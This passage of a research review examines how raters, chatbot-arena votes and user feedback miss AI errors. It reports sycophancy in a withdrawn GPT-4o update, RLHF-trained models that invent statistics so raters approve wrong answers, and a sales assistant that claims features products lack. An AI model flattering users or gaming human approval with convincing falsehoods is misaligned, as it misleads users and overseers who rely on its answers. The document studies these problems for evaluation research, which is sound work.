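The wrong answers in the puzzle experiments were chosen at random, which gives good evidence that wrong advice itself lowered accuracy. Otherwise, accuracy might be lower when the advice was wrong because AI makes more mistakes on questions that people also find hard. Planting errors also makes it practical to study mistakes that a good system would rarely make, and to compare how people treat them with and without payment.

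But the researchers chose the error rate, as in the experiments on confidence, so the results can't show how often AI misleads people in daily life. The errors may also have been harder to notice than ordinary ones. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answers that people find most tempting, and the film questions concerned details that few people remember. An ordinary mistake might contradict something the reader knows well.

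Regular users may also learn where their chatbot tends to fail, or they may stop checking after a long run of correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people are just as likely to stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually right. Shaw told Dolan that his experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". He also warned that showing people an AI answer is different from letting them choose when to consult a chatbot, although in the film experiments having that choice made little difference to how often people admitted they didn't know.

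People can be much harder to mislead in other settings. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of AI systems, and wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of cases where they were right at first. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them. By the rough estimate above, people who opened the faulty chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment lost more than half of the answers they would have got right alone (27 points out of at most 47). The tasks were very different, but one likely reason for the contrast is that the teams already had their own answer to compare with the advice.

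Having an initial answer protected teams less when the AI systems agreed with each other. If the systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams abandoned a correct one rose above 10%. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as a team, the team missed 64.5% of its opportunities to correct it.

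## Votes and user feedback on deployed systems

Votes on public voting sites come much closer to everyday use than the experiments do, because the errors aren't planted. But usually nobody has checked which answer was right.

### How Arena collects votes

The best-known site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. At any point in the conversation, the visitor can vote for one model, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and does not count votes cast after that, according to Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors. Arena reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

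Voters decide for themselves what makes an answer better. Someone who wanted a quick recipe may prefer the shorter of two accurate answers, and only the person who asked knows what they wanted. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert the votes into one score per AI system and ranks the systems by score.

### Adjusting the ranking for style

In 2024 the ranking had some surprises. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the larger Claude 3 Opus was only sixteenth. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, tested whether length and formatting were responsible. The method, called style control, adds the style differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

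$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k)}},\qquad z_k=\mathrm{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here *β* is a model's score, *f* is the amount of a feature in an answer, and *γ* is that feature's weight in the votes. The features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33. LMSYS does not define the unit after "normalize", but it is presumably one standard deviation, the usual choice.

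Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A weight of 0.249 means that if two models are equally strong and one answer is a unit longer, the longer answer should win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the equation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers also tend to have more lists.

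A six-point advantage was enough to change the rankings. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell to eleventh place, Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth, and Claude 3 Opus rose to tenth.

This doesn't mean that length fooled the voters. Each model has its own score in the equation, so the weight for length comes mainly from how votes between the same two models shift as the difference in length between their answers changes. A model may write more on a question because it has more to say. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. In such cases style control takes away credit that the model deserved.

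The adjustment can also leave undeserved credit in place, because it covers only the features that someone thought to measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emojis and emotional tone, but a confident manner or an impressive vocabulary could still win votes that the adjustment misses.

### Citations on Search Arena

Search Arena is a section of the site for models that search the web and cite what they find. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes from its first seven weeks. Voters again tended to choose longer answers (a weight of 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209).

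The researchers examined about 800 conversations to find out whether the quality of the citations mattered. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into pairs of a claim and the web page cited for it. It then read each page and classified it as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. Human experts checked some of these classifications. The researchers counted each kind of pair in each answer and included the three counts in the Bradley-Terry formula.

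Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. As with style control, these weights apply to one unit of normalized difference between the answers, not to one extra citation. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one unit ahead in either type of citation should win 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The near-equal weights would make sense if voters notice the number of citations but seldom open them. That would also fit the Theta experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which sources did help people judge answers, if those participants had more reason to use the links.

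However, long answers tend to contain more citations of every kind, and Miroyan and colleagues do not mention controlling for length when they compared types of citation. Some of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations may therefore be a preference for longer answers. A claim with an irrelevant citation can also be true, so a vote for an answer containing one isn't necessarily a vote for a false answer.

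Some evidence suggests that voters respond to better information even without citations to count. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the general site, hiding the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but voters preferred the one with search on questions that asked for a specific fact (p = 0.012). They may have recognized that its answers were more accurate or up to date. They may also have liked its exact dates and figures, which can make an answer seem reliable whether or not they are correct.

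### Researchers as voters

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to questions about scientific literature, such as what is holding back the use of large RNA molecules in medicine. It collected 20,832 votes, initially from 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training in the task. Both models in a comparison receive the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and the site strips headers, bullet points and other formatting from their answers.

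The table compares the weights on the three sites. Each percentage is the chance that an answer one unit ahead wins when the two models are equally strong.

| Feature of the answer | Chatbot Arena | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.249 (56%) | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| More citations | – | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| More supporting citations | – | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
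| More irrelevant citations | – | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |

The researchers rewarded citations that supported the text and penalized those that didn't, and they cared less about length and the number of citations. The comparison in the last row is inexact because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one class. The researchers may have penalized the contradicting citations and been indifferent to the irrelevant ones.

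Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, using a statistical model that accounts for more differences between the answers. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer draws evenly on many sources. An answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3 for diversity, and one that cites a single paper eight times scores 0.

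An answer one standard deviation ahead in diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, but one ahead in number of citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. Once diversity is held constant, extra citations are largely repeated references to the same papers, which may explain why researchers disliked them. Length no longer had a significant effect (−1.2 points). Answers with more content that the other answer lacked did 4.2 points better, so some of the earlier preference for longer answers may have been a preference for more content.

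### Expertise, task or recruitment

The researchers' expertise may explain these differences, but SciArena also differs from Search Arena in its questions, its answers and how it recruited voters.

The type of question clearly affects how much voters favor longer answers. On Search Arena, where the voters were ordinary visitors, the weight for length was only 0.156 when people asked for a specific fact, close to SciArena's 0.141. But question type can't easily explain SciArena's low weight, because most questions there ask for explanations, the state of a field or its open problems, and on Search Arena the preference for length was weakest for simple facts.

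Stripping the formatting probably explains little either, since the weight for length on Chatbot Arena only fell from 0.267 to 0.249 when LMSYS controlled for formatting. A more likely explanation is that SciArena gives both models the same passages. On Search Arena, a longer answer may come from a model that found more information, but on SciArena the longer answer has the same sources to draw on as the shorter one. Voters who wanted more information would then care less about length on SciArena, whether or not they were experts.

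Experts can also prefer longer answers. Hou and colleagues analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of scientific questions with ratings by PhD-level annotators. An answer one standard deviation longer was 21.4 points more likely to win, a much larger effect than on any of the voting sites. The sample is small, and all the answers came from the same two models. If one model's answers were both longer and better, the apparent preference for length could have been a preference for that model.

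The case for expertise is stronger for citations. A researcher who knows the literature may, without opening a link, notice that a paper doesn't say what the answer claims, or prefer the better-supported answer because its claims are correct. But the researchers were also recruited and trained for the task, while anyone could vote on Search Arena without logging in. Some of their care may come from that training, or from knowing that the organizers would compare their votes with a colleague's. The annotators of ResearchQA also penalized answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation, and a patient reader could notice that mismatch without expertise.

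Separating these explanations would require showing the same pairs of answers to equally well-trained researchers inside and outside the field. The difference could be considerable. Three of SciArena's creators reviewed 150 votes from the wider scientific community. They could not judge 17 because they didn't know the subject, and they considered 12 of the other 133 wrong.

### Arena's factuality ranking

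Arena has acknowledged that votes may miss factual errors. According to its blog index, Arena introduced a ranking on 14 July 2026 that combines votes with automated fact-checking. The new ranking is optional, and the ordinary one remains the default.

Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits the answers into individual claims. It keeps only claims that are objective and can be checked on the web, so it would keep a claim about the US president's age but not one about whether he is doing a good job. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against a set of verified claims.

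The first version covered more than two million claims, 1.3 million from about 130,000 ordinary battles and 700,000 from about 40,000 on Search Arena. In ordinary battles, 87% of the claims were true, and the average answer contained five checkable claims. On Search Arena, 89% were true, and the average answer contained nearly ten. If mistakes were spread at random, at least one would appear in about half of the ordinary answers with five claims (1 − 0.87⁵) and about two thirds of the search answers with ten (1 − 0.89¹⁰). Mistakes probably cluster in some answers, so the real shares are likely to be lower, but voters must often be choosing between answers with at least one error.

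To decide a battle on factuality, Arena compares the average probability of truth on each side and converts the difference into a result between 0 and 1:

$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\bar p_A-\bar p_B)/T}}$$

A result of 0.5 is a tie, and the constant *T* determines how much a given difference counts. For example, if *T* were 0.1 and the averages were 95% and 85%, the more accurate answer would get 0.73 of a win. Arena chooses *T* so that these results vary about as much as the human votes do.

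A composite Bradley-Terry model then finds the scores that best fit both kinds of result, with a weight of 25% for factuality and 75% for votes. For two models considered alone, the combined chance of winning is roughly the weighted average of the two results. A model that wins 60% of the votes against a rival but averages only 40% on factuality would have a combined figure of 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55%. It would lose its lead only if its factuality result fell below 20%. Arena says that models which are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard", but that depends on their lead in votes being small. For example, a model that wins 52% of the votes would lose its lead if its factuality result fell below 44%.

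The rules also cover answers that contain no checkable claims, which Arena calls abstention. If only one answer makes claims and they are true on the whole, the battle is a tie on factuality. If they are false on the whole, that answer loses. If neither answer makes claims, only the vote counts. An answer that refuses the question can therefore never lose a battle on factuality, and Arena relies on voters to penalize it.

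The number of claims doesn't matter either. An answer with nine true claims and one false claim loses to an answer with a single true claim, although most people would find the first more useful. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) concedes that the checking is "very pedantic" and cites this as a reason not to rank models on factuality alone.

### Popular models and fooled voters

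Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between popularity with voters and factuality. OpenAI's and xAI's models tended to rise or stay level as factuality received more weight, while Anthropic's and Google's tended to fall or stay level. This does not show that voters often choose the less accurate answer, because the correlation compares averages for whole models and can be weak even if no voter ever does so.

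Suppose voters compare answers from two models in 100 battles. Model A writes more clearly, and model B is slightly more accurate. Voters always choose the more accurate answer when the two differ in accuracy, and otherwise they usually choose the clearer one.

| | Battles | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more accurate | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B more accurate | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Equally accurate | 80 | 60 | 20 |
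| Total | 100 | 68 | 32 |

A less accurate model can win easily even when no voter has been fooled. Conversely, if larger models are both more accurate and more pleasant to read, popularity and factuality will be correlated even if voters judge only the writing.

Models on these sites may also be too similar in accuracy for accuracy to decide many votes. In the Search Arena study, the models answered between 89% and 93% of short factual questions correctly, but won between 29% and 67% of their votes. The smallest OpenAI model had the lowest share of votes won, although it answered slightly more of the factual questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest.

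A more informative measure would be how often voters chose the less accurate answer in battles where one answer was clearly more accurate. Arena has votes and factuality results for the same battles, but its announcement compares models and subjects, not individual votes. Surge AI, which sells expert ratings and so has an interest in the result, says it disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes but does not explain how it judged them.

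Even a count of individual votes would be only as accurate as the fact-checker, which is an AI. Arena argues that models are becoming better than people at checking facts, and an agent that searches the web has information that a hurried voter lacks. But calibrating the agent's probabilities doesn't make it better at telling true claims from false ones. The announcement gives no error rate for the checker.

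Arena also defines a claim as true if it agrees with credible sources on the internet. If those sources contain a mistake, as search results did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the checker may well accept an answer that repeats it. The 87% and 89% are therefore one AI system's estimates of how often others are right.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, unlike votes between two answers, can improve when every answer becomes more agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly because it had relied too heavily on these ratings.

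OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

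OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It says user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

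OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumb ratings, direct choices between answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. But the update had partly trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so counting them was a poor test of whether it had learned to please people too much.

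Several of OpenAI's expert testers, who design how the models behave and talk to each new version before release, said that the model felt slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favorable numbers, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

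The episode is limited evidence about lay raters. OpenAI gives no figures for the thumb ratings or the user test, and it changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. The testers were experts on model behavior, not on the subjects people asked about, so their unease doesn't show that subject experts would have spotted more factual errors. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend before it withdrew the update.

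The company kept using thumb ratings, but said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for flattery, and let concerns from its expert testers block a release even when the user tests looked good.

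## Paid annotators, reward models and training experiments

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update it withdrew, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. Researchers have studied the steps of training separately. An annotator may miss a mistake because the answer sounds confident. A reward model trained on many such ratings may score confident-sounding answers higher, and a chatbot trained to score well with that model may then sound confident more often, whether or not it is right. There is some evidence for each step, although critics have challenged the best-known training experiment.

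### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked workers on Prolific to judge texts written by language models that are now long out of date. The texts summarised news articles, described products and explained tasks such as making sloe gin. One group of annotators gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and another looked for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests.

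The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual mistakes much less. Anyone can see a refusal at once, but finding a factual mistake may take a search. Annotators also agreed less about factual mistakes (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). The analysis could count only the mistakes that annotators had noticed.

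In a second experiment, hidden instructions changed the style of the answers. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to sound cautious and uncertain. Two more asked for very simple or very technical language. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many actually contained errors. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

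| Instruction to the model | According to annotators | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Annotators reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many there as in the cautious ones. Even if every reported error was real, annotators caught only about a tenth of the errors in assertive answers, compared with more than half in cautious answers.

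The annotators were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests that few did so thoroughly. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes on a pair, in which they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

The exact percentages are uncertain. With 300 answers divided among five instructions, each percentage is based on about 60 answers, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The researchers also combined several annotators' verdicts by majority, so an error that only one of them spotted did not count. The researchers were also checking answers in an experiment they had designed themselves. But these problems don't easily explain why annotators reported three times as many errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, when the researchers found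 the opposite pattern.

Technical language did not hide errors in the same way. Annotators reported about as many errors in technical answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer. Assertiveness and complexity both correlated with overall scores (0.68 and 0.53), but people may see good answers as more assertive.

An overall impression can also affect judgements of specific qualities. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different question. Annotators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factually accurate, even though an irrelevant answer can still be accurate.

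Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, also found that evaluators often mixed up correctness, relevance, bias and consistency when rating several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written, sometimes with plausible-looking citations. But each round changed both the tasks and the rating forms, so it is hard to tell whether the denser tasks, the new forms or fatigue made evaluators less careful.

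### What reward models learn about jargon

A reward model's training data records which answers annotators chose, but not why. If the chosen answers contain more jargon, the model may learn to score answers with jargon higher, even if annotators chose them for their content.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such patterns in a public collection of preference ratings used to train four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This preference is so slight that it would take about 500 such pairs to distinguish it from an even split. When only one answer was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

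In ordinary pairs, the answer with jargon may also be better in other ways. To isolate the jargon, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers in technical language and then rewrite those versions in plain language, so that both answers in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. They did the same for other features. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority decided. For jargon and length, the judges were Prolific workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

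| Version with more of the feature | Chosen by people | Scored higher by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |

People clearly preferred plain language, which counts against the idea that jargon generally impresses lay raters. But GPT-4o was instructed to make the plain version easy for non-experts to understand, so people may have chosen the answer they could follow. They also had to explain each choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than someone voting on a website. Because both versions were meant to have the same content, the comparison can't show whether jargon makes people overlook a wrong claim.

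The reward models' 47.5% is close to an even split, so they did not favor jargon either, but they had not learned how much people disliked it. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, compared with about 49% if their choices had been completely unrelated to people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness) correlated with the choices of people and reward models. The average correlation was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and clearly positive for reward models (+0.36), but results varied widely between features. With lists, for example, reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

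Jargon in the training data often came with other features that annotators liked, which is one likely reason for the mismatch over jargon. To correct it, the researchers took 750 pairs in which neither answer had jargon, rewrote the rejected answer in technical language, and trained the reward models further on these pairs and 250 ordinary ones. The share of pairs in which the jargon version scored higher fell by 25.8 percentage points, to about the human level, and the models did about as well as before on a standard test.

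Similar corrections for lists and flattery slightly increased disagreement with people. Like Arena's adjustment for style, this method works only for features that developers thought to look for.

### Agreeing with the user

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes sycophancy as a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user is saying something false, whereas jargon can appear in both right and wrong answers.

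The best-known study of sycophancy is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they analysed human ratings from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training models to score well with a reward model sometimes made them agree with users at the expense of the truth.

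Sharma and colleagues also tested whether sycophantic answers could mislead people, but Wen and colleagues point out that the prompt explicitly told the model to deceive. The test is therefore evidence that a model can write persuasive falsehoods on request, but it provides little evidence about whether RLHF makes a model do so without being asked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found no such preference among human judges in their controlled pairs of answers. GPT-4o wrote one version of each answer to validate the user's opinion and echo their wording without overdoing it, and the judges chose that version about half the time. One possible reason is that the opinions were generated for the study, so the answers were not agreeing with anything the judges had said themselves.

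### How training can magnify a small preference

Even a slight preference in the ratings can have a large effect on a chatbot. RLHF usually rewards high scores but penalizes the chatbot for moving too far from its original behavior. In mathematical terms, training looks for the answer probabilities *π* that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score for answer *y*, and *π*₀ is the chatbot's original set of probabilities. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The coefficient *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

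$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If answers with jargon score Δ*r* higher than otherwise equal plain ones, training multiplies the odds of jargon by *e*^(Δ*r*/*β*).

A preference of 54.4% corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, under the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose that *β* is 0.1 and that 20% of the original chatbot's answers contain jargon. Training multiplies the odds of jargon by the raters' odds (54.4 to 45.6, or 1.193) raised to the power of 1/*β*, here the tenth power, which is about 5.8. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.46, so 59% of the answers now contain jargon.

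The table shows how the result depends on *β*. It also includes the preference for lists, again assuming that 20% of the original answers have the feature.

| Raters' preference | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.2 | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.4% (jargon) | 23% | 38% | 59% |
| 65.5% (lists) | 32% | 86% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the reward model adds the same amount to the score for the feature on every question, that the answers are otherwise equally good, and that training reaches the optimum. For jargon, the assumed amount is probably too high, because the calculation attributes the whole 54.4% preference to jargon itself. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon, their reward models gave it no clear advantage. The example shows how much training can magnify a preference, but it doesn't predict that RLHF will fill a chatbot's answers with jargon.

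Length is a more likely case, since the reward models did favor longer answers. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes wrote long, lower-quality answers.

Training magnifies good preferences too. If raters choose right answers over wrong ones only 60% of the time, the odds in favor of a right answer are 1.5 to 1. Training that raises those odds to the tenth power would multiply a chatbot's odds of being right by about 58. A chatbot that was right half the time would then be right 98% of the time. But if only one in 1,000 of its answers to a hard question was right, training would raise the share to only about 5%, so on such questions it may change style much more than correctness.

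### Training experiments with human judges

Hosking and colleagues found an early sign that RLHF might make models more assertive. They compared Meta's Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, trained on preference scores by another method. When people rated the two models' answers as equally good, they tended to find Llama 2's more assertive. But the models also differed in size and training data, so the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

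A better test compares the same model before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this for two tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. In the reading task, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote solutions to difficult problems.

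The raters were fairly skilled. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. For programming, they hired ten students with Python experience, who could run each program on their own test cases. Before the main experiment, they dropped people who did badly in practice or were careless. In the reading task, they paid twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one.

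But the raters had only ten minutes for each program and three for each reading question. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, and a person reading at normal speed gets through perhaps a fifth of one in three minutes. The raters could in principle check every answer, but they often had to rely on the model's argument.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that raters mostly tried two or three simple test cases, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as different people's verdicts correlated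 with each other (0.63).

| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training the model made raters approve more of its answers, although the answers were hardly more correct. To make the false positive rates comparable, the researchers calculated them only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first reading experiment, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

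The other figures suggest that raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more trusting of every answer. Greater trust alone could also have raised the false positive rate. Each extra approval of a wrong answer adds a mistaken verdict, while each extra approval of a right answer removes one. If correctness did not change, the increase in wrongly approved answers is therefore half the sum of the table's changes in approvals and mistaken verdicts.

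Almost all of the additional approval went to wrong answers. In the first reading experiment, raters approved about 11 more wrong answers out of every 100 answers ((6.0 + 15.6) / 2) and about 5 fewer right ones. With Arena votes, they approved about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one. In programming, they approved about 14 more wrong answers and no more right ones.

Raters did not seem to put less effort into judging the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

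The raters' comments show that the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to catch before training, because some defended one option and then switched to the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of statistics the model had made up. The Theta experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that contradictions are one of the few warning signs people can use without knowing the subject. Training seems to have removed some of these contradictions without correcting the answers.

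The trained model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests. Some faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's solution to the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters could see that it was wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests the problem came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

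### Doubts about the training

These results may not apply to RLHF as developers normally carry it out. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and made it unusually easy for models to earn rewards without doing the task properly. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

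The original paper, by Wen and colleagues, also gives a reason for caution. Its list of training inputs for the reading task includes the question and the answer options but not the passage. If the list is complete, the model had to argue about a text it hadn't been given, and inventing evidence would have been an obvious way to earn a reward. The list may be abbreviated, though, since some of the model's arguments quote the passage.

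Despite this criticism, the experiment is still good evidence that a more consistent argument with better-looking evidence can mislead capable people who are short of time. Whatever made the answers change, real raters read them and approved many more of the wrong ones. The criticism matters more for the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments, for which the experiment is much weaker evidence.

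Chandna and colleagues say they are not questioning the claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. But knowing that an incentive exists isn't enough to predict how often a model will act on it. Wen and colleagues also tested small models that are now old. Developers today may combine human ratings with other rewards, including rewards for correctness, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

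### A sales assistant trained to please

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) offer separate evidence from another pair of small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They use Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as talk that is indifferent to truth. Most of the statements they study have a definite meaning, unlike the random sentences in the earlier surveys.

The models played an assistant in an online shop. The customer could see only the prices of three products and asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen on a television. The assistant's product information sometimes did not mention the feature. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF that aimed to satisfy the customer immediately. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

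| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so an assistant that always said the product had the feature would have had support for the claim 33% of the time. Before training, the assistant's information supported the claim in 73% of the cases where it said the product had the feature. After training, the figure was only 39%, while the share of answers that received the highest satisfaction rating had risen to more than 80%.

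The customer is in a similar position to a lay rater judging a medical answer. A customer who can see only the price can't tell a true claim about the screen from a false one, and the false one is more pleasant to hear. An assistant trained on the customer's satisfaction at that moment earns little reward for saying that it doesn't know.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the assistant had become confused about the products or had just stopped reporting what its information indicated. They measured this with a Bullshit Index:

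$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

Here *p* is the model's internal belief, the probability it gives to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it. The value of *y* is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*.

Suppose an assistant puts the probability of the feature at 90% for half of its products and 10% for the other half. If it claims the feature only for the first half, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the feature for 90% of the first half and 80% of the other half, the correlation falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. In the shop experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that the model was less committed to reporting the truth, not so much confused about it.

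A low score on the index does not show that an assistant is honest. An assistant that claimed the feature only for products it believed lacked it would have a correlation of −1 and score 0, the same as an honest assistant. Liang and colleagues accept this because they regard a consistent liar as attentive to the truth. The index also measures belief indirectly, through answers to multiple-choice questions, and training could change those answers without changing anything that deserves to be called a belief.

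The index also requires a mixture of true and false statements. If an assistant admitted a defect in every product, its answers would all be the same and the correlation would be undefined. This may affect the scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which Liang and colleagues obtained using only cases where the truth was unfavorable to the product. They warn that scores so close to the maximum leave little room to detect further increases.

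### Empty talk and misleading truths

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of suspect language. Three are empty rhetoric (fluent talk without substance), weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "many experts say") and claims without evidence. The fourth, paltering, means using true statements to mislead, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk.

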